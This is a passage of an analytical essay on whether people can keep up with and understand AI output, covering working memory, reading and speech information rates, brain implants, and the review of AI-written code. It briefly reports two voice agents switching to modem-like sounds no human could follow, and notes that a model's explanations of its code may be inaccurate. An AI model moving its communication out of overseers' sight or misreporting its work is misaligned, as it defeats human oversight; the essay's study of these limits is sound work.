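| 20 minutes | 9.2 | 1.8 | 16.6 |
| 10 minutes | 8.5 | 2.2 | 14.8 |

Low scorers with no time limit solved one or two more problems than those with one. Random guessing would get about two right, so this gain is the difference between guessing and solving a few of the easiest problems. High scorers were still about 14 problems ahead without a limit, compared with about 15 in the 20-minute group and 13 in the 10-minute group. Students with a small working memory didn't catch up either. Their disadvantage was somewhat smaller without a limit, but the change wasn't statistically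 significant.

More time closes very little of the gap on this test, but students with no time limit could stop whenever they liked, and they spent only 12 minutes on average. Those given 20 minutes typically finished with half their time left, so their lower scores seem to have come from time pressure rather than from running out of time. Nobody has shown what a low scorer would achieve with a whole day and a strong reason to persist.

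The students with high scores were also slower. With no time limit, a student two standard deviations above average spent about 26 seconds longer on each problem than one two standard deviations below, and most of the extra time went to the hard problems. High scorers may react faster to a digit on a screen, but they work longer on difficult problems, so the weaker students weren't just doing the same work more slowly.

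Still, a low score doesn't show an intelligence gap as this report defines it, because nobody gave the test-taker an explanation. Raven's problems rely on a small number of rules, such as a shape moving one place to the right in each row, and students partly learn these rules during the test. Somebody who can't find a rule may understand it at once when a teacher points it out. Reasoning tests measure whether a person can find an answer alone, whereas an engineer reading an AI system's advice has to follow an answer the system has found. Following an answer is usually easier than finding one, and IQ scores are only indirect evidence of how well a person can do it.

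### How many things a person can hold in mind

The best evidence for a fixed limit on understanding comes from working memory. Miller's older estimate of about seven items came largely from tasks in which people repeat a list, where rehearsing or grouping the items improves their results. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan separates performance on such tasks from a more constant central store, which holds three to five meaningful items in young adults.

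Working out how four items affect each other is a different task from holding them in memory. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how well people do this by asking them to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. Two variables interact if the effect of one depends on the other. For example, wind might endanger a bridge only when the river is high. In a three-way interaction, that dependence changes with a third variable, such as traffic. Halford's team chose interactions because leaving out any variable can change the answer, so people can't easily break the problem into smaller ones.

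Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. With five-way interactions, participants did no better than chance. They could see the data in graphs and didn't have to memorise it. This suggests that having information on paper doesn't remove the limit when the reader has to relate all of it at once. The engineer in the first section's bridge example had to combine seven such conditions, well past the point at which these participants failed.

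In a University of Queensland article (1998), Halford said that overloaded decision-makers typically have all the knowledge and skills they need but struggle with how much they must integrate in a single decision. The gap here therefore isn't obviously one of speed or knowledge. In another University of Queensland article (2005), he warned that a worker in this position may switch to a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. Someone reviewing an AI system's advice could easily do the same, for example by checking only three of seven conditions, finding them in order and approving the result. Participants' confidence fell along with their accuracy, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests people may at least notice when a task is too complex for them.

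People usually get around the limit by chunking, or treating several things as one. Boing Boing's *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) gives the example of a baker who thinks of adding the eggs rather than of breaking each one into the bowl. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master replaced about sixteen pieces correctly and a beginner about four. The master lost this advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. Years of play had taught him to see groups such as a castled king and its pawns as single items, so he could recall more pieces from real games even though his memory was no larger than the beginner's.

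People have to learn chunks through practice, and they can't do this in every subject. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes research on experts such as firefighters, who often recognise a type of fire and know what to do without comparing options. Practice produces this skill only where the subject is regular and people soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters and livestock judges get such feedback and become good at their jobs, but experience helps parole officers and intelligence analysts much less because they mostly don't get it. If an AI system works on problems whose results take decades to appear, its users may never form the chunks they would need to follow its work.

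Chunking also hides what is inside the chunk. A driver can think about speed as one quantity instead of distance and time, which leaves room to think about other things. But to work out what happens if the same journey takes twice as long, she has to separate speed into its parts again. For the bridge, a concept such as "icy conditions" could replace temperature and wind only if the two always mattered in the same combination. If wind also changes the meaning of the river level, the engineer still has to keep wind in mind separately, and the chunk doesn't reduce the number of items she must track. Chunking therefore helps much more with material that has reusable parts than with material in which everything depends on everything else.

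### The claim that 30 IQ points prevent communication

The popular claim that people whose IQs differ by more than about 30 points cannot really communicate rests on weak evidence. If it were true, a machine far above the human range could not explain itself to people. The claim goes back to Leta Hollingworth, an American psychologist who studied twelve children with IQs above 180. In *Children Above 180 IQ* (1942), she wrote that a pattern of leadership will not form, or will break up, if leader and followers are more than about 30 points apart. Later writers turned her remark about leadership into a "communication range". Hollingworth measured the children's IQs and observed their social lives, but she did not test whether other children understood what they said. Twelve children in unusual circumstances are also a weak basis for a general law.

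In 1985, the psychologist Dean Simonton published a mathematical model of how a person's intelligence affects their influence in a group. In the model, a more intelligent member has more to offer the others, but fewer of them can understand what that member says. Influence therefore peaks at about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above the group's average. This number follows from the model's assumptions. One of them is that understanding declines as the difference in intelligence grows, so the model isn't evidence for that decline.

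John Antonakis, Robert House and Simonton tested the prediction in 2017 on 379 middle managers in private companies. The managers took a short intelligence test, and colleagues rated their leadership. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then declined, close to what Simonton had predicted. But the colleagues did not rate how well they understood the managers. A very intelligent manager might get poor ratings because she uses long words, or because she is impatient or spends little time with her staff.

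None of the three studies measured communication. A suitable experiment would have people explain something new to listeners 30 IQ points below them, then test whether the listeners could use it. The frequency of such differences is also a reason to doubt the claim in its strict form. If IQs follow the usual bell curve, about one in six pairs of people chosen at random differ by more than 30 points. If communication failed between that many people, it would be hard to miss in schools, hospitals and families. It is probably true that explaining takes more effort as the difference grows, and that people often don't make the effort.

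### Yampolskiy's incomprehensibility argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy extends the communication range to machines. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that advanced AI will be unable to explain some decisions in a way that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that no human will completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions.

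Yampolskiy's example for the first claim is a bank's neural network that weighs a hundred facts about a loan applicant. A list of all hundred facts and their weights would be accurate but useless to the applicant. An explanation that mentions only the top two would be readable but would leave out 98 others that affected the decision. He supports the claim with a counting argument. No method can shorten every long string of digits without losing information, because there are fewer short strings than long ones. Some decisions must therefore have no short, complete explanation.

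This argument is sound, and Suzuki and Wang prove a similar point more precisely. But the argument describes only a bandwidth gap, and it sets a standard that few human explanations meet. A loan officer who says that an applicant's debts are too high also leaves things out, but her explanation is still useful if paying off the debts would get the applicant the loan.

For the second claim, Yampolskiy argues that understanding an idea takes a minimum level of intelligence. He says that universities set entrance tests for this reason, and that applicants in mathematics average 163 on the quantitative part of one American test, while those in history average 148. These averages don't establish a minimum, because people who choose mathematics have usually practised it more. Yampolskiy adds that the order may be reversed for verbal scores, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale of intelligence.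 He also mentions parents who tell a five-year-old a simplified story about where babies come from. This gap in understanding is real, but the child will probably understand the full account in ten years.

He then predicts that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be out of reach, "as no person has ever tested so high". But an IQ of 250 has no clear meaning, because modern IQ scores measure a person's rank in a population, not an amount of ability. A score of 130, for example, means that a person did better than about 98% of the population. On a bell curve, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. Only about one person in 10²³ would score 250, so no test publisher could find anyone to calibrate a score that high.

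In Hollingworth's time, testers calculated IQ differently, dividing a child's mental age by her actual age and multiplying by 100. On that scale, a four-year-old who performs like an average ten-year-old has an IQ of 250, but most adults can understand a ten-year-old. The formula doesn't work for adults, because their test performance stops rising with age.

Neither version of the scale has a true zero or equal steps, so it makes no sense to say that a machine is twice as intelligent as a person, or that the step from 190 to 220 is as large as the one from 100 to 130. On Kovacs and Conway's account, an overall score is informative about people because those who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, and it is less informative about the most able people. A computer can multiply faster than anyone and still fail at a task that a child finds easy, so an average of its abilities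 would be a poor guide to which of its ideas people could follow.

Yampolskiy has two further arguments that don't need an IQ scale. One relies on Gödel's result that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system. He reasons that if explanations are like proofs, some decisions have no explanation. But a machine that uses the same system can't prove those statements either, so it has no advantage over the people reading its explanations. Yampolskiy also says that his comparison between decisions and mathematical statements need not preserve what a decision is about.

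His other argument compares memory. He writes that a machine that can keep a trillion items in mind at once would seem to have infinite memory to people, who can keep about seven. He allows that people could in theory match such machines given infinite time, but expects them to fail in practice. This argument is more promising because the number of items a system can relate at once, unlike an IQ score, still has a meaning outside the human range. Halford's participants failed at five interacting variables. A decision that depended on fifty, with no useful way to group them, would be far beyond any person's working memory.

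## How fast people can take in information

Working memory limits how many things a person can combine at once. A separate limit is how quickly a person can take in new material, which researchers measure in bits per second. If an AI system writes much faster than people can read, they will miss most of its output even if every sentence is easy. Measurements of how fast people take in information also help to judge one popular remedy, connecting brains directly to computers.

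### Measuring speech in bits

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Two bits settle a choice among four and three bits a choice among eight. In language some possibilities are much likelier than others, so the general formula uses probability:

information in an item = −log₂(probability of the item)

A syllable with a probability of 1/8 carries three bits of information, and a syllable that was certain to come next carries none. Researchers calculate the information rate by averaging the bits per syllable over many syllables and multiplying by the number of syllables per second.

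Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, measured how fast people speak and how much information each syllable carries in 17 languages. They recorded 170 native speakers reading versions of the same 15 short texts aloud, and counted syllables per second, excluding pauses. They used large collections of written text to estimate how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before it in the same word. Basque had the least information, at 4.8 bits per syllable, and Vietnamese the most, at 8.0. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* compares 5 bits to guessing among 32 possible syllables, and 8 bits to guessing among 256.

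Speakers of languages with less information per syllable tend to talk faster. The average information rate over all the recordings was 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5. A Basque speaker needs about eight syllables to convey 39 bits, and a Vietnamese speaker needs about five. Individual speakers varied a good deal, but the languages were significantly closer to each other in information rate than in speaking speed. This suggests that some limit in speakers or listeners keeps the information rate within a fairly narrow range.

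The figure of 39 bits per second is probably too high, because it doesn't account for what a listener can predict from earlier words. "Protein" is a rare word, but it is not very surprising in a sentence about the benefits of eating fish. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from roughly the previous half-minute of talk. In recorded English conversations, they found about 4 bits per word and 13 bits per second. More than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit. The result depends on who is predicting, so an old friend who can finish the speaker's sentences receives fewer bits from the same words than a stranger does.

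### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements from typing, video games, memory contests and laboratory tasks, and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their simplest calculation is for an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. They count five characters to a word. A random choice among 26 letters would carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one:

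2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister explained a typist's rate of 10 bits per second in terms of how many different things the typist could type in the next second. There are about 1,000 possible strings of letters, which is roughly 2¹⁰.

A typist's fingers might limit her speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perceiving from moving. In one contest, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record-holder studied his cube for 5.5 seconds, which works out at 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards took in 18 bits per second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 5.

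The senses receive far more than this. A cone cell, which detects colour in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the roughly six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Only about one bit in a hundred million therefore affects what the person does. Zheng and Meister do not know why. Deliberate thought seems to handle one thing at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one by one, but the brain has far more neurons than such a slow process appears to need.

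The figure of about 10 bits per second is only an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister's list runs from 5 bits per second, for pressing the right key when a lamp lights up, to between 30 and 50 for recognising an object. Reading runs at 28 to 45. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for the implant company Paradromics, puts the bottleneck at less than 50, which fits this range better. The difference hardly matters beside a billion, but it does matter to someone planning how much a team of reviewers can read. The first section's estimate that reading the 56 billion bits of a small language model would take fourteen years also looks optimistic. At 45 bits per second, it would take nearly 40.

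*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises an objection published by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski. The limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which by their account occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Someone who trips and recovers adjusts many muscles in a fraction of a second without deciding anything. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including such signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

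Zheng and Meister's original article gives a partial answer, because it counts only differences that matter to the task. If a typist hits a key slightly harder, the text stays the same, so the count does not change. Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The solver's choice of turn counts, but the grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch that carry it out do not. On this definition, the figure of 10 bits per second measures how fast people make choices. Zheng and Meister sometimes describe it as the throughput of a whole human being, and Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right that it is not. But reading an AI system's explanation is deliberate work, and Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for that.

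### Brain implants as a remedy

Elon Musk co-founded the brain implant company Neuralink partly so that people could keep up with AI. In remarks from 2018 that Zheng and Meister quote, he said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow, and that a fast connection to the brain would let them live in symbiosis with AI. His argument assumes that people think much faster than they can type or talk.

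Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the feeling that many things are going on in the mind at once. They say it arises because a person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, even though the person can only do them one at a time. They predict that Elon Musk would communicate through a brain implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never overcome this limit.

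This evidence is indirect, because the people measured used their ordinary eyes, hands and voices. Jiang accepts that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings could exist and that only experiments can show how fast it is, but expects extra electrodes to bring diminishing returns. They would pick up more of the brain's activity, including words that the person considered and rejected or was merely reading. The person would still have to choose which words to send, which takes time.

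The devices in the table below send information out of the brain. The typing and implant figures come from Zheng and Meister, with the speech implant figure converted to bits in the same way as typing. The other two come from *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, in which people moved a pointer to targets. Pointing and writing are different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

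| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typing | 120 words per minute | 10 |
| Speech implant (2023) | 62 words per minute | about 5 |
| Handwriting implant (2021) | 90 characters per minute | 1.5 |
| Mouse | | 4.8 to 6.4 |
| Brainfingers (no surgery) | | 0.3 to 0.5 |

Implants like these can greatly help people who cannot speak or type, but a healthy person who switched to one would communicate more slowly. Newer implants may be faster. An implant that only matched the speed of ordinary speech would not settle the dispute, since both sides expect that to be possible. Musk's view would gain support if someone with an implant composed new sentences much faster than anyone can talk, and confirmed afterwards that the sentences were what they had meant.

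Musk's complaint about fingers concerns output, but understanding an AI system depends mostly on input. There is less evidence about input. Some implants send signals from a video camera to surviving cells in a blind person's eye, but all the patients who had them were still legally blind when Zheng and Meister wrote. They suggest having a computer describe the scene aloud instead. Jiang argues that nobody could simply write a skill such as piano playing into a brain, because the skill depends on the player's own hands and on long practice. Jiang sets aside whether an implant could deliver knowledge, which is the case that matters for keeping up with AI. Someone who received the text of an argument through an implant would still have to think it through.

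### Reading speed and machine writing speed

Language models write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A commercial model can easily produce 100 tokens a second, or about 75 English words. This is 375 bits per second by the typist calculation. Xie and Alanwar give the usual reading speed for English non-fiction as 238 words a minute, or about four a second. The model therefore writes about 19 times as fast as a person reads.

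A model can write a single report faster than a person can read it, but the reader can still finish by taking longer. If the model never stops writing, or its owner runs a thousand copies, no reader can catch up. Keeping up with a thousand copies writing continuously would take about 19,000 people reading at all times. An implant that made people read ten times as fast would reduce that to 1,900, but the owner could bring it back to 19,000 by running ten times as many copies. Even if Musk is right about the brain, a faster connection would not let people keep up for long with everything such systems write, so they would still need to decide what to read.

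Machines also don't have to communicate with each other in a form that people can follow. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents began talking in English, each confirmed that the other was an AI, and they then switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could understand.

### Why bits are a poor measure of understanding

Bits measure how much text a person can get through, but not how much they will understand. A string of random binary digits carries a full bit per digit but has no meaning. The champion who memorised 1,467 digits learned nothing about the world from them, despite taking in about as many bits as a listener gets from two minutes of conversation.

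A short sentence can carry a large idea because its words call up knowledge that the listener already has. Xie and Alanwar compare a vocabulary to a codebook, a table that sender and receiver share. The word "car" only identifies an entry in the table, and the listener already knows that a car has wheels and an engine. In one experiment they cite, two people repeatedly described the same abstract figure to each other. The first description was of a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. After several rounds it was just "the ice skater", which the pair could understand because of their earlier descriptions.

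The sentence about the bridge, "A seized bearing has shifted the weight onto the east pier", has eleven words. It carries about 44 bits at the average for conversation and takes under four seconds to say. An engineer learns from it why the bridge is unsafe and where to look for damage. Someone who doesn't know what a bearing does hears the same words, and by Shannon's measure may even receive more bits, because he finds the words less predictable. Repeating the sentence slowly will not help him, because he has a knowledge gap. Teaching him about bearings might take an hour, but afterwards he could understand similar sentences in a few seconds each.

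Mathematics relies on this more than ordinary language does. Xie and Alanwar describe an analysis of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean. Mathematicians define terms using other terms, which have their own definitions. Replacing every term with its full definition makes the text grow exponentially with the number of layers of definitions, while the text as mathematicians write it stays about the same length. Readers benefit from the shorter text only after they have learned the definitions.

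People who use the same words can also disagree without noticing. Another study that Xie and Alanwar cite found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that the others shared their meaning. An AI system and its reader could likewise accept the same sentence and mean different things by it.

Counting bits also doesn't measure the effort of combining information. Bergey and DeDeo point out that "John threw the trash out" is harder to process than "John threw out the trash", even when both are equally predictable. The seven conditions that make the bridge unsafe are a more extreme case. If each condition is either present or absent, the list contains at most seven bits, which would take less than a second to take in even at Zheng and Meister's rate. Taking in information faster could not help the engineer combine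 the conditions, because she already has all the information.

### Pictures, displays and questions

*Leverage Laws* (2026), which proposes a way of analysing how people work with AI agents, claims that a good diagram or dashboard can deliver information several orders of magnitude faster than prose. This is plausible for the bits that reach the eye but doubtful for what the person takes in, because Zheng and Meister's figures show people getting about as many bits per second from recognising objects as from reading. Sharp vision covers only a small area around the centre of gaze, and Zheng and Meister argue that people feel they see a whole scene in detail because they can look wherever they like.

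Pictures may help because the visual system processes all parts of an image at the same time, before slow deliberate thought begins. A reader can notice one stray point among a thousand on a chart without examining the others, but would have to search for it in a table of the same data. This works only if the important fact shows up as a visible difference, such as an odd position or colour. Halford's participants had graphs and still did no better than chance when five variables interacted.

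Pictures also preserve details that words lose, and describing a picture can make people remember it less accurately. Xie and Alanwar describe a large replication of an experiment in which people watched a video, described a face from it, and later tried to pick out that face from a line-up. People who described the face 20 minutes after the video were 16 percentage points less likely to choose correctly than people who had not described it. For people who described it straight after the video, the drop was 4 points. A reviewer who reads a model's verbal summary of an image may therefore benefit from looking at the image too.

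Asking questions reduces how much the person has to read. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one thing from about a million. If the engineer can ask which of a million additions contributed most to the warning about the bridge, she may not need to read the rest.

Questions also let the system adjust to the person. Bergey and DeDeo found that listeners say something like "yeah" or "uh-huh" about every 23 seconds, typically after the speaker has become more predictable, and that the speaker's information rate then rises again. Unlike a written report, a system that answers questions can make similar adjustments, skipping what the engineer knows and going back over what she has misunderstood.

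People are still limited by how fast they can ask questions. *Leverage Laws* estimates that people can output at most around 20 bits per second, the rate of speech, and notes that a better display cannot make up for slow input from the user. Knowing what to ask is probably harder. A player of Twenty Questions can narrow down the possibilities because she knows roughly what they are, but an engineer who has never thought about the bearing will not ask about it. The engineer also has to rely on the system to say which additions mattered, and may have no reason to look for an important one that it leaves out.

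## Software written faster than people can review it

Programming is a good test of the speed explanation, because a trained engineer can follow almost any line of an ordinary program. A typical line checks whether an account balance is below zero, or adds a name to a list. If engineers can't keep up with software that AI systems write, it's probably not because the individual lines are too difficult.

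At most software companies, an engineer who wants to change a program submits the proposed edits as a pull request, and a colleague reads them before they become part of the shared code. During this code review, the colleague checks for defects and also learns how that part of the program works.

In 2006 the software company SmartBear published a study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. Reviewers who read more than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects per line than average. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, at roughly ten tokens a line, produces 36,000 lines in an hour, which would take 80 hours to review at 450 lines an hour. Models spend many of their tokens on planning and failed attempts, but even if only one token in twenty ends up in the finished program, reviewing an hour's output would take four hours.

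### How much code AI systems write

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) then added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

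The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

Horizons also look much shorter in companies' everyday work. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), estimates based on METR's trend at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figures are still rising fast, however. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the company's agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves,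 finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. A success rate near one half is awkward for reviewers, because they still have to find out which tasks succeeded.

Progress has also been uneven, with models improving fastest at work that a computer can check automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America also reports. Deciding whether a correct program is also sensible still falls largely to people.

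AI now writes most of the new code at some leading companies. Google put its share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's production software in May, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). These figures come from the companies and don't measure how closely anyone read the code. Other firms probably have lower shares. In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

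The total volume of AI output has also grown. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. By August, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

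### Review as a bottleneck

The best evidence on how this affects review comes from Chen and Stratton (2026). *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* analyses about 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet.

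Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. They found no sign that the tasks had become larger. Reviews took longer, more of the changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. The method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends, and the data end before the newest models came out. Even so, the results suggest that a good part of the extra code was waiting for someone to review or repair it.

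Reviews can also take longer without reviewers reading each change more thoroughly. Code output per engineer at Anthropic tripled in a year, and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that customers say many pull requests get only a skim. The company was launching an automated reviewer at the time, so it had a reason to stress the problem.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI-written code its owners can explain. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team behind the tool has stopped expecting to explain all of its code. The team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program.

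Long before AI, large programs were too big for one engineer to understand completely. An engineer who didn't understand one part could usually ask the colleague who wrote it. When a model writes the code and nobody reads it closely, nobody at the company may understand it. The engineer can ask the model to explain the code, but its explanation may not be accurate.

### A trial of AI help and understanding

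Shen and Tamkin (2026), two Anthropic researchers, tested whether programmers understand code that an AI has helped them write. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, they recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program can work on other jobs while it waits for one, such as a download, to finish.

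The engineers had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's account of the trial, with the largest difference on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

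Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
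| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The engineers who asked for explanations did about as well as those who worked without AI, or better. The two who scored 86% and the four who scored 39% all let the assistant write the code, but the two then spent a few minutes asking about it. These groups are tiny, though, and the engineers chose their own way of working. People who ask follow-up questions may already be more curious or more able, so we can't conclude from the table that asking questions caused the higher scores.

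Both groups in the trial finished with around ten minutes to spare on average, and they knew that a quiz was coming. Those who scored badly had time to study their code but mostly didn't, perhaps because the researchers had encouraged them to work quickly. Their low scores seem to reflect a knowledge gap that asking a few questions might have closed. Giving reviewers more time may therefore do little to improve their understanding unless they also have a reason to seek it.

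### Amdahl's law

If people insist on understanding everything, the time this takes limits how much faster the whole job can go. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the general point about computers in 1967, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that becomes faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose an engineer spends six hours of a ten-hour job understanding the problem and the code, and four on everything else. If AI cuts those four hours to zero, the job still takes six hours. The speed-up is 10 / 6, or about 1.67, and making the AI write faster cannot increase it.

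In October 2026, the blogger Dynomight estimated a gain of 50%, which is close to this limit. The formula gives exactly that gain, a factor of 1.5, if understanding takes 60% of the job and everything else becomes six times as fast, or if understanding takes two-thirds of the job and the rest becomes instant.

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part takes as long as before, but in Chen and Stratton's data, review times rose. If the engineer needs eight hours instead of six to understand code she didn't write, the speed-up falls to 1.25, and at ten hours it disappears.

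The limit also disappears if people skip some of the understanding. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR estimate that AI capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. If research followed Amdahl's law, a doubling would mean either that understanding had taken at most half of the original time or that researchers now do less of it. The estimate is too uncertain to show which is true, and progress in AI also depends on computing power.

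### Smaller changes and tests

Many teams ask for smaller pull requests. Working memory is limited, so a reviewer can relate the parts of a 100-line change more easily than those of a 2,000-line one. Smaller pull requests probably improve understanding of each change, but the total amount of reading stays the same, and some errors appear only when changes are combined. For example, one change might store prices in cents instead of euros, while another adds an invoice that still treats the stored numbers as euros. A reviewer could find nothing wrong with either change alone, but once both are merged, the invoice charges the customer a hundred times too much.

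Testing code takes much less of people's time than reviewing it. A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the result against the expected one, and a computer can run thousands of tests in minutes. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, and code that passes them can still be bad. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports on AI solutions to SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. The software's maintainers rejected half of the solutions that passed the tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. Poor quality may not harm today's users, but it makes the program harder for the next engineer to understand.

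A formal proof can go further than tests by covering every possible input, provided someone has first stated exactly what the program should do. Neither method requires anyone to know why the program works. An engineer with only test results can install the program with some confidence, but still has to read the code to adapt it.

### Shorter programs and summaries

Compressing code is a more promising way to help people understand it. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) describes a system from Letovsky's doctoral research in the 1980s that searched a program for familiar patterns and replaced each with a reference to a named entry in a library. For example, twenty lines that sort a list of customers by age could become the single instruction "sort customers by age", which lets an engineer skip the details. Letovsky argues that how easy a program is to understand depends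 in important part on how long it is when written using definitions its readers share. An AI system can make its code needlessly hard to follow by repeating a pattern fifty times without naming it.

Letovsky concedes that size can't be the only criterion. Programmers sometimes compete to write the shortest possible program, and the winning entries are notoriously unreadable. Like a definition in mathematics, the library also helps only people who have learned it.

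A summary in ordinary language is even shorter, and the engineer doesn't need a library to read it. But it can leave out or misstate what the code does. Letovsky's method avoids this problem because the rewritten program does exactly what the original did, and the engineer can run it. A summary may be most useful as a guide to which parts of the code to read. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who asked for explanations also had the code, so their scores don't show how well a summary works alone.

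### AI reviewers

Several companies now have AI systems review AI-written code. Anthropic uses a team of agents on nearly every pull request, and InfoQ describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Human reading speed no longer limits the search for defects, because a company can run more AI reviewers whenever it runs more AI writers.

There is decent evidence that models find defects people miss. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, human judges preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than the reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless. But the model sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the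 model did alone and made fewer false reports, so they helped mainly by filtering its output.

A critique is useful partly because it is narrow. If an AI reviewer flags that line 40 divides by zero when a list is empty, an engineer can check this without reading the other 2,000 lines. But she learns little about the rest of the program, and nothing when the reviewer finds no fault. AI reviewers therefore do more to verify code than to explain it. They may also overlook the same problems as the model that wrote the code, especially if both had the same training.

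### Delay when the code keeps coming

An engineer who has an afternoon to review a change of 500 ordinary lines will usually understand it. Slowing down closes the gap for that single change, so it is a speed gap by the definition used so far. It is less clear that delay helps when the next change arrives before she has finished.

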